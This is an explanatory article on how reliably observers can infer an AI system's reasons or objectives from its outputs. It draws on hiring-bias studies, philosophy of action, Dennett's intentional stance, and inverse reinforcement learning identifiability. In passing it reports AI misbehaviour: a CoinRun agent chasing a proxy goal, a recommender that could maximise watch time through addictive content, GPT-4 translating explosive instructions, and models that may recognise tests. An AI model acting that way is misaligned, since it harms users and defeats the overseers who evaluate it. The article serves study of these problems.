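# How reliably people infer an AI system's reasons from its outputs

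## What does it mean to infer an AI system's reasons from its outputs?

Inferring an artificial intelligence (AI) system's reasons from its outputs means working back from a visible result to whatever in the system caused it. Most people who deal with an AI system see what it produces but not how it produces it. When a search engine ranks pages, a video site recommends a film or a chatbot refuses a request, they form some view of why. Philosophers discussed this kind of inference for people, animals and thermostats long before modern machine learning. It matters in practice because users, employers and safety researchers often judge a system by the motive they read into its behaviour.

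Suppose a company receives 200 applications for an accounting job. A program scores them and passes the five highest to a recruiter, who sees the shortlist and the applications but not how the program scored them. The recruiter says the program chose one applicant, Dana, for her twelve years in auditing. But the company had trained the program on its past hires, and a line in Dana's application about belonging to a rowing club raised her from ninth place to fourth. Whether the recruiter is wrong depends on what she meant by a reason, and people use the word in at least four ways.

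### Four things people call the reason

People often use "reason" to mean an input feature, the part of the application without which the selection would have been different. If someone deletes the rowing club from Dana's application, changes nothing else, reruns the program and finds her in ninth place, rowing made the difference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind. The researchers generated 100 résumés for 100 Singapore job advertisements. To each they added a short section of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders, which gave 40 variants per job. Eighteen language models then scored every variant from 1 to 100. The job-relevant content was identical, so all variants for a job should have tied for the top score, but on average a given group had a résumé at the top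 for only about 30 percent of jobs.

The models gave the best results overall to résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, but the gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged only about six percentage points. Most of the departure from a tie was common to all the groups. An observer who attributed a particular rejection to ethnicity could therefore easily be wrong, even if the model had a measurable ethnic bias.

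A feature can also affect a model's outputs without being detectable in any single one. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compared male and female versions of the same résumés across five models. The models estimated salaries about 1 to 3 percent higher for the male version in every combination of model and assigned persona, but the tone of their written rationales hardly differed. Someone reading one application and its rationale would have seen no sign of the difference. The direction of an effect may also not hold from one study to the next. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones.

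A system's reason can also mean its objective, the quantity it was built or trained to increase, or behaves as if it were increasing. The program in the example was rewarded in training for giving high scores to people who resembled the company's past hires. "Dana resembles past hires" is then a true answer to why she is on the list, but it doesn't identify which line of her application produced the resemblance. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a video recommender whose objective is watch time. The recommender can maximize watch time equally well by matching the viewer's taste or by showing addictive material, so knowing its objective isn't enough to tell whether its policy is helpful or manipulative.

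The observer may instead ascribe a belief or an intention, saying that the program thinks Dana will stay and wants staff who stay. Ward and colleagues define such ascriptions in a way that can be tested. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed the money without the fire, he would have no reason to set it, so he intended to collect the money. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect. A further condition excludes outcomes that don't affect the comparison.

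An observer can test whether a machine intended an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and checking whether the machine's behaviour changes. When a user reported a possible heart attack, GPT-4 (a 2023 language model) urged a call to the emergency services and warned against self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get an ambulance to come. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence more plausibly changed how the request looked, but a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with a definition of intention based on the agent's own beliefs and utility only for an agent that chooses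 optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when that strictly increases its utility.

Finally, a stated reason may describe the designers' purpose rather than anything in the software. Someone who says "it picked Dana because she is competent" may mean only that the company installed the program to find competent accountants. That purpose can differ from what drives the software's behavior. In CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. Ward and colleagues report that when other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

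### Having a reason and acting for it

Twelve years in auditing is a good reason to shortlist an accountant, but it may have had nothing to do with why Dana was shortlisted. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, and yet "this reason not be the reason why he did it". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* illustrates this with someone who could turn on the television to watch a favourite show, but who turns it on out of loneliness. Davidson argued that the reason why someone acts is the one that causes the action, which in this example is the loneliness.

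*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making this causal view dominant among philosophers of action, though it has opponents. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that causalists also have to explain why one reason outweighed another, and that people can call one reason stronger than another without treating reasons as causes. The dispute matters less for a shortlisting program, since nobody doubts that something in its computations caused the score. But Davidson's distinction still applies, because a feature can justify a selection without having produced it.

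Causation alone is not quite enough either. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, describes Davidson's later example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. The wish caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason. Something similar can happen with a program. If Dana's long career gives her a long résumé, and the program scores long résumés higher, then her experience caused her selection, but only by making her résumé longer. Tan and colleagues checked their data for an effect of length and found that length did not predict the outcome.

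### Predicting a system without describing its mechanism

An observer can predict what a system will do while being wrong about its mechanism. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies of prediction. Someone taking the *physical stance* works out what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the material and assumes the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, a chess player might predict that a computer won't take their knight because it knows it would lose a rook by doing so.

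All three stances apply to the shortlist. An engineer could in principle trace every electrical state of the machine. Someone using the manual expects five names in order of score. The recruiter, who supposes that the program wants good accountants and believes what the applications state, expects to see Dana. How readily people take this last stance towards machines is a question for psychology, but whether it predicts what a machine does is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on who takes it.

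That success comes from order in the behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same order. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, shows this with grids of 900 black and white dots. One program prints alternating bands and then adds random errors. Another scatters black dots thickly around five positions, then sharpens the contrast by letting small groups of neighbouring dots take the colour of the majority. Both produce five dark bars. "Five bars, with some noise" is a much shorter description than a list of 900 dots, which is Dennett's criterion for a real pattern, and anyone who uses it to bet on the next dot will make money in either case. Close inspection of the bars' edges can distinguish the two processes, but the bettor doesn't need to do this. For Dennett, talk of beliefs also captures a pattern in what an agent does, and whether a matching structure inside the agent produces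 that pattern is a separate empirical question.

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher whom Dennett treats as his main opponent, set a stricter standard. According to Dennett's *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Fodor holds that beliefs and desires are real states with definite contents that help cause behaviour. Some recent work on language models applies a similar standard. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looks for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to attributes such as expertise, and tests whether they mediate hiring decisions. One test is to push the activity along such a direction and see whether the decision changes, which it did for adaptability and collaboration.

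The same observer can be right on Dennett's view and wrong on Fodor's. Suppose the recruiter believes that the program wants people who will stay, and uses that belief to predict the next fifty shortlists far better than her colleagues do. For Dennett, this predictive success is what makes such an ascription true. For Fodor, she is mistaken unless some state inside the program represents staying and helped to produce the scores. Dennett even allows that two interpretations of one agent might predict equally well overall but disagree about a crucial case, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

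Dennett's standard may be enough for forecasting ordinary shortlists. But a claim about why the program chose Dana is about what produced one selection. The causal standard is better for that claim, because the mechanism determines what happens when the applicants or the circumstances change. How much of the mechanism even a perfect observer could infer from outputs alone is a formal question.

### Confabulated rationales

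Psychologists have studied how people give false but sincere reasons for their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known study, shoppers choosing from four identical pairs of stockings tended to take the pair furthest to the right, then cited qualities such as softness or colour. Later critics have doubted that position drove the choices. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, replies that the answers can count as confabulation either way, because the shoppers gave an explanation that the relevant evidence did not support and believed it, whereas a liar would have known it was baseless.

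Bortolotti's definition does not require the story to be false, since a person without evidence may be right by luck. A narrower term, *confabulated rationale*, is useful for observers of machines. It means a coherent, sincerely offered reason that played no part in producing the selection. If auditing experience added a few points to Dana's score and rowing added many, the recruiter's answer is incomplete, but it is not a confabulated rationale, because auditing experience played some part.

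An ordinary wrong guess can also name a reason that played no part, so the difference must lie in how the speaker arrived at the reason. A recruiter who has read thirty shortlists, seen auditors on nearly all of them and says "probably the auditing" is reasoning from evidence. If the program was actually selecting rowers, and the rowers in those pools happened to be auditors, she is wrong, but a shortlist full of shopkeepers who row would change her mind. The recruiter in the opening example had only one list and a plausible idea of what accountants need. She might explain five names drawn at random just as fluently. If she would, her account of Dana doesn't depend on what the program did.

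Figurative talk and justification can also be mistaken for confabulation. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, and the advice protected his water pump without committing anyone to a theory of what lightning wants. "The program likes auditors" may be similar shorthand. For justification, Bortolotti imagines a shopper who hears "why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify the choice, and does so. A recruiter whose boss asks "why Dana?" may likewise be defending the choice, without having any view about the software. An experimenter who wants to count confabulated rationales therefore has to ask what caused the selection, in words that can't be taken as a request to defend it.

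### Scoring an observer

The most direct score compares the observer's answer with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what produced the selection. A researcher can know this because she built the program, or because she varied one feature and held the rest constant. Suppose she knows which of the résumé's four sections was decisive and asks the recruiter to name it. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. But if hobbies were decisive in half the trials, a recruiter who always answers "hobbies" would score 50 percent without having learned anything from the outputs. The chance level therefore has to account for such habits.

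Establishing the ground truth about a system's reasons requires a baseline for how much its outputs vary when the same input is run again. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), changing the demographic cues in a CV altered shortlists about as much as rerunning the models did, and somewhat less for GPT-6.1 Sol. If Dana drops off the shortlist after an edit to her application, the edit is a candidate reason only if she would usually have stayed on it in a rerun without the edit.

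Another score ignores the stated reason and measures how well the observer predicts the system's output on new or altered inputs, which researchers call *simulatability*. The chance level can be very high. If 200 applicants compete for five places, an observer who answers "rejected" every time is right in 97.5 percent of cases. One who must name the five and picks at random gets an average of only 0.125 names right. Dennett gives the example of treating a lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is. The predictions come true, but everyone already knew the lectern would not move. Chess is a fairer test of this approach, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. He estimates that it usually eliminates about ninety percent of the legal moves. If the move played is among those left, a random pick from them is about ten times as likely to be right as a random pick from all the legal moves.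 Even excellent prediction does not establish the system's reason. Where rowers are nearly always auditors, a recruiter who believes the system favors auditors will predict the shortlist about as well as one who knows it favors rowers.

The remaining score compares confidence with accuracy. Observers are well calibrated if about 80 percent of the claims they make with 80 percent confidence turn out true. Dennett's bettors are calibrated in this sense, because they expect their pattern to fail at a certain rate and set their odds to match. Calibration matters for oversight because someone who knows that she is guessing will look for more evidence before she acts. Yet an ignorant observer can do well on this score too. Someone who gives each of the 200 applicants a 2.5 percent chance of a place is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. The mean squared difference between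 the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a place and 0 for a rejection, measures both calibration and the ability to tell applicants apart. Giving every applicant a 2.5 percent chance scores 0.025 × 0.975, or about 0.024, and the recruiter must score lower than that before her confidence reflects any knowledge of how the program chooses.

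## Could a perfect observer recover the reasons from outputs?

A perfect observer sees every choice a system makes, remembers them all and reasons without error, but never looks inside the system. If she can't work something out, nobody can work it out from outputs alone. She can rule out many reasons, but she needs assumptions that the outputs don't supply to identify a single one. Much of the theory concerns which assumptions she needs and how strong they have to be.

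### Bayes' rule and the shortlist

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. For an observer who is choosing between candidate reasons, it takes this form:

P(reason | outputs) ∝ P(outputs | reason) × P(reason)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability she gave to a reason before she saw any outputs. The term before it is the *likelihood*, the probability of the outputs if that reason were true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". She multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate reason, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

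Suppose the recruiter thinks the shortlisting program selects on either skill or postcode, and gives these rules probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. She then watches it select twenty applicants, all skilled and all from the favoured postcodes. Each selection has a probability of 0.95 under either rule, so the likelihood of all twenty is about 0.36 under both. The likelihood therefore cancels out, and her probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1, as they would after two thousand such selections.

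The twenty-first selection is a weak applicant from a favoured postcode. This selection had a probability of 0.95 under the postcode rule and 0.05 under the skill rule, a ratio of 19 to 1. Multiplying by her prior probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for postcode and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for skill, which rescale to about 0.68 and 0.32. A second selection like it would raise postcode to about 0.98. These results depend on her prior, and if she had started with only a 1 percent suspicion of postcodes, the first such selection would have raised it to 16 percent.

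Now suppose the favoured postcodes are exactly the ones nearest the office, and a colleague suggests that the program favours people who live nearby. This rule predicts the same selections as the postcode rule, so no shortlist changes the ratio between them. This is an example of *underdetermination*, where several reasons fit the same outputs equally well. The calculation also can't identify a reason that nobody has put on the list.

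### From a path to a goal

An observer can also use Bayes' rule to recover a goal from a series of movements. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) had a dot travel across a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. Inverse planning works backwards from the dot's path to its goal. The observer works out how probable the path would be if the dot were heading for each goal, then applies Bayes' rule. To calculate those probabilities, Baker and colleagues assumed that each step carries a penalty and that the dot usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty, with some random error.

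How much an action reveals about an agent's goal depends on what else the agent could have done. In one of the mazes, a solid wall stands between the dot and two goals, A and B, in the far corners. The shortest route to either goal goes round the end of the wall, so an observer can tell almost nothing about which goal the dot is heading for until it has passed the wall. One more step towards A or B then makes the goal nearly certain. If the wall has a gap, the same detour is evidence for A much earlier, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

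Baker and colleagues also describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically towards a single destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be heading to her next errand. They built a model for each possibility. The turn is a random error in pursuing one fixed goal in the first model, and sensible behaviour with a more complicated goal in the other two. The changing-goal model came closest to what people inferred in their first experiment, but that is evidence about what people expect. The example matters to the theory because the same path can be good planning towards one goal and bad planning towards another.

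### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists study a more general version of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns behaviour that earns as much total reward as possible. The reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, is the formal counterpart of an objective. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how to infer the reward function from the behaviour.

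The setting is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central theorem. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

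(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it starts there and follows its policy. The inequality therefore requires that, from every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action.

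A constant reward always passes this test. If every state gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, every state has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Whatever the agent does, it moves to a state with value 10, so the left-hand side is zero and every policy is optimal. Anything a system does is therefore consistent with its being indifferent to everything, and Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule out indifference. They don't regard this as a serious problem. Their standard for success requires an observer to identify every reward function except a constant one, so an observer who meets it can be wrong only about an agent with no preferences.

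Other reward functions are harder to rule out. The theorem gives a set of linear inequalities, and infinitely many reward functions may satisfy them. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects one of the reward functions that fit, but the agent's real objective may be another, under which its favourite action is only slightly better than the next.

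### Differences that behaviour can't reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which differences between reward functions remain hidden from an observer with unlimited data. One of them is *potential shaping*, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along any route, the additions cancel out except for the number attached to the starting state, which the agent can't change, so its choices stay the same. A delivery robot that earns points only at the customer's door can therefore behave exactly like one that also earns points for getting closer and loses them for moving away. An observer couldn't tell from a robot's behavior whether it was rewarded for approaching the door or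 only for reaching it.

Agents with different rewards can also behave identically when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain reward of 4. One agent gets 10 for X and nothing for Y, another gets nothing for X and 10 for Y, and a third gets 5 for either. The action is worth 5 on average to all three, so they all take it, and an observer can't tell which outcome, if either, each agent prefers. The observer also can't infer from behaviour the reward for something that is impossible in the observed environment.

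How much else stays hidden depends on how the agent chooses. A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which actions are best, so the sizes of the rewards can vary a good deal without changing its behavior. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. Researchers often assume that an agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it takes inferior actions less often the worse they are, by a fixed formula. The frequency of each mistake then shows how much worse that action is than the best one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the observer knows the formula and sees the agent's full policy, only potential shaping and the reshuffling of rewards between chance outcomes remain hidden.

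These ambiguities are harmless if she only wants to know what the agent should do in the same environment, because every reward function that fits will usually recommend the same actions. They matter when the environment changes. If X becomes nine times as likely as Y, the action is worth 9 to the first agent, 5 to the third and 1 to the second, which will now take the certain 4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of outcomes change, a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give the affected actions any value. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on how an action turns out as well as on the action. Under that assumption, even a complete record of behaviour in one environment cannot guarantee anything about what the objective would lead the agent to do in another.

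### When the observer doesn't know how the system plans

So far the observer has known how the system turns its objective into actions, whether perfectly or with a particular pattern of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines that infer what humans want, but their argument also applies to people inferring an AI system's objective.

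They describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The observer already knows the agent's whole policy π, so she can predict everything it does. Her task is to split π into a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

Any reward function at all will work. For a proof, take a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann go on to describe three degenerate pairs that fit every policy. For the shortlisting program, they amount to these:

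- The program has no objective, and its planner simply produces these shortlists.
- The program gets a reward for selecting exactly the people it does select, and its planner takes the highest reward on offer.
- The program gets a penalty for selecting exactly those people, and its planner takes the lowest reward on offer.

A more troubling rival explanation comes from reversing a sensible one. Suppose a chess program wins nearly all its games. The sensible explanation is that its objective is to win and it plans well, but a program whose objective is to lose would make the same moves if its planner always picked the move that served that objective worst. Reversing both the objective and the planner leaves any agent's behaviour unchanged.

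Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest account, can't separate an objective from its opposite, and it may well favour an account that no one would accept. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. In any pair the observer might choose, applying the planner to the reward function yields π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair is π plus a line or two of code, so it is close to this minimum. The reversed pair adds only a couple of minus signs to the sensible one.

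They argue that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify every bias. In a well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it may be weaker for a simple program than for a person. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is very short. But the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to refute the appeal to simplicity.

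The argument also exposes something that the shortlist calculation took for granted. The observer assumed that a program selecting on skill would put skilled people at the top. Without some view about planners, she has no value for P(outputs | reason). Armstrong and Mindermann write the likelihood of a policy as a sum over all possible planners, each weighted by its prior probability:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

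If the observer has no prior over planners, the sum is undefined and she can't apply Bayes' rule. Observing the system in more environments doesn't help, because the reversed pair fits its behaviour in all of them.

Hardly anyone would believe that the chess program wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. They attribute this to what they call *normative assumptions*, shared beliefs about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which people didn't learn from observation alone. The difference between the two readings would also affect the program's behavior if an engineer kept its objective and replaced its planner with a conventional one. A program that wanted to win would still try to win, but one that wanted to lose would start giving its pieces away.

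### Assuming that the system is rational

The obvious remedy is to make such an assumption openly, as Dennett does in the intentional stance. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality, "revises downward as circumstances dictate", and attributes to the system the desires it ought to have. For people, Dennett's basic list of desires includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Assuming rationality rules out the reversed chess program, because a planner that always picks the move it rates worst is as far from rational as possible. The list of desires also gives an observer of people a strong prior. A shortlisting program has no comparable list, so its observer has to fall back on what its makers wanted, which may not be the objective it acquired.

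More precise assumptions about the agent narrow the range of possible rewards further. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch start from the fact that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified, and offer a resolution for agents with *entropy regularisation*, which in effect rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. As with Boltzmann-rational agents, the pattern of less favoured choices then carries information about the reward. These results show that the inference can succeed to a well-defined degree if the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses.

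An observer often won't have an accurate model of how the system turns its preferences into choices. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of choice are known to be wrong in most applications. Random errors do limited damage because they average out over many observations, but an observer who expects only random errors will mistake systematic ones for preferences. Suppose a fault makes the shortlisting program read only the first page of each application. Applicants who describe their best work on page two will consistently do badly. An observer who assumes competent planning will conclude, with growing confidence as she sees more data, that the program places little value on that kind of work.

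*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that completely eliminating either ambiguity or wrong models will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. An engineer who knows how a system searches or how its developers trained it has better grounds for modeling its planning than anyone has for modeling a human's. But someone who sees only the system's outputs doesn't have that knowledge.

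### Choosing the situations

An observer can also create situations in which the system's choice is informative. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car on an empty motorway. The car stays in its lane at the speed limit however it weighs safety against speed, so hours of watching reveal nothing about that trade-off. If another car is in the lane it needs to enter, it must either cut in ahead or brake and merge behind, and its choice is evidence of how it weighs the two.

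Amin and Singh worked out how much an observer can gain in this way. They separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is only a matter of units, because an agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves in every environment like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second arises because the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in the right environment, and she can remove it. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when that doesn't lengthen the path. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, then y is rewarding too, and the observer has learnt something about how the two rewards compare.

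If the experimenter can set up any environment, she can recover the whole reward function apart from its units. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the best state is left. She finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. An agent that accepts the gamble when α is below 0.3 and refuses it above 0.3 values the state at 0.7, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each round of gambles halves the range in which this threshold could lie, for all the states at once. The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision she wants. Measuring a hundred states to within 0.01 would take about 21 experiments.

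Nobody has that much control over a real agent's surroundings, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares. One square carried a reward of 10, five carried a reward of 1 and the rest carried nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They then had the experimenter choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this strategy does nearly as well as the best possible one if it is allowed somewhat more experiments.

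Seeing an agent in a variety of situations matters more than the agent's willingness to help. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a method in which a human and a machine act together, so that the human can actively resolve the machine's uncertainty about the reward. Even with this help, the ambiguity remains if there is only one environment.

In the shortlist example, the experimenter would submit strong applications from unfavoured postcodes alongside weak ones from favoured postcodes. If skilled applicants nearly all live in the favoured areas, a passive observer might wait for hundreds of shortlists before seeing one informative selection, whereas the experimenter gets one each time. She must assume that the objective stays the same across experiments and that the agent always pursues it competently, which is harder to guarantee with language models that may recognise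 a test. She also still needs an assumption about how the agent plans, because the chess program whose objective is to lose would pass as one trying to win in every experiment she could devise.

### Whether there is anything left to find

Suppose the observer can predict every selection the system would make in any situation anyone could set up, and two accounts of its objective still fit. A follower of Dennett, who holds that predictive success makes such an account true, may deny that the observer is missing anything. If two accounts make all the same predictions, there may be no fact about which is correct. This is a stronger claim than underdetermination, which allows that there is a fact but that the evidence can't reveal it.

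The reply is convincing when two explanations differ only in units. Asking whether an agent "really" values a state at 4 or at 1 is like asking whether a price is really in dollars or in cents. The reply is less convincing when the explanations differ over which input feature a program uses. An engineer could read the shortlisting program's code and see whether it contains a table of favoured postcodes or calculates each applicant's distance from the office.

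The reply also requires the observer to predict the system's output in every possible case, and someone who sees only ordinary shortlists is far from able to do that. The postcode rule and the distance rule have agreed on every applicant so far. If the company moves its office across town, only the distance rule will start to favour different people.

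## When and why do people attribute intentions to machines?

An observer who sees only a system's outputs has to assume something about the system, and people readily assume that it wants something. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a box with a flap for a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about characters with motives, often describing the large triangle as a bully to the other two.

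A student who saw a chase may have been right about what the animators meant to depict, even though the shapes themselves had no motives. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, quote Heider's later explanation of why viewers saw characters. He wrote that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" when taken as mere movement, but that "a unified structure appears" once the viewer reads motives into it.

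Psychologists call this *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits, motives or feelings to something that isn't human. Heider's explanation doesn't account for why people do it more with some things than with others, or why some people do it more. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors. The first is knowledge about humans, which everyone has plenty of and applies most easily to things that look or move like a person. The second is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, called *effectance motivation*. The third is the wish for company.

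There is some evidence for each of the three factors. Young children, who know about themselves before they know much about other things, anthropomorphise animals freely. People with a strong desire for control rated two dogs in more human terms than other people did, and lonely people attribute more human qualities to their pets and gadgets. None of the factors requires the thing to have motives, and a designer can trigger the first by adding eyes.

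### Unpredictable machines

Waytz and colleagues tested the second factor, on the theory that people look for a mind when they can't otherwise predict what a thing will do. They first asked 112 students about their own computers. Students whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among the other 63). The malfunctions may not have been the cause, since someone who knows little about computers might both have more trouble with them and find them more mysterious.

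In one experiment, researchers varied only how they described a machine. Thirty-two people rated 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read a description that made Clocky predictable: the owner could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no mention of a choice. The researchers asked for literal answers. On a scale from 1 to 7 for such things as intentions, consciousness and emotions, participants gave the unpredictable gadgets an average of 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. They also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so the higher ratings weren't simply a result of liking those gadgets more.

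The effect also appeared when people dealt with a machine directly. Visitors to a Chicago science museum put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The program gave its answers in random order, but some visitors got five yeses and five nos, others got eight yeses and two nos, and others got two yeses and eight nos. On a scale from 1 to 5, the visitors' ratings of Asimo's mind averaged 1.87 with the even split, 1.57 with mostly yes and 1.26 with mostly no. The difference between the even split and mostly yes was too small to be reliable by itself.

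Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of a human, and 62 percent chose predictable movement. This is evidence against the objection that an unpredictable gadget merely reminds people of a human. In another experiment they kept the machine's behaviour constant and changed the observer's motivation. Sixty-three people watched six videos of a robot, each of which stopped before the end. In one, a person hits the robot, and on-screen text then gives two possible endings, in which the robot strikes back or retracts. Half of the participants had to predict the endings, for a dollar per correct answer. They rated the robot's mind at 2.20 on a seven-point scale, against 1.65 for those who only watched. But they also rated its other qualities, such as usefulness and strength, slightly higher, and the two increases did not differ significantly.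 The payment may partly have made them more favourable to the robot in general.

All these averages are near the bottom of their scales. Most participants denied that the machines had minds, though they denied it somewhat less firmly when the machines were unpredictable. The experiments are better evidence of what increases anthropomorphism than of how common it is. The effect of unpredictability still matters for anyone interpreting a machine's misbehaviour. Waytz and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more likely to see an intentional agent behind an event if it was negative or unexpected, and a harmful error by an AI system is usually both.

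### Explaining what a robot did

A humanoid robot has a face and hands, which ought to make human explanations come to mind more easily. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of what iCub did, such as a malfunction or calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity or a desire. On a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), the average was 40.73.

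On average, people therefore leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation, but averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. Their answers tended to cluster near the ends of the slider, as if only one kind of explanation fit each story.

Having another person in the story seems to have made a difference. Of the eleven stories in which iCub appeared with one person, eight had an average above 50. Only one of the 21 stories without a person did. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that social and solitary stories did not differ, but they tested whether answers to the social stories rose and fell together from one respondent to the next, not whether the averages differed. The stories also differed in other ways, including the wording of the explanations,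 so the pattern is only suggestive.

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies. People attributed mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, but socially interactive behaviour appeared to alter this ordering. The observer's age and motivation and the robot's appearance also mattered. Chatbots are computer programs without faces, but people may attribute mental states to them more often than the ordering suggests, because conversation is socially interactive.

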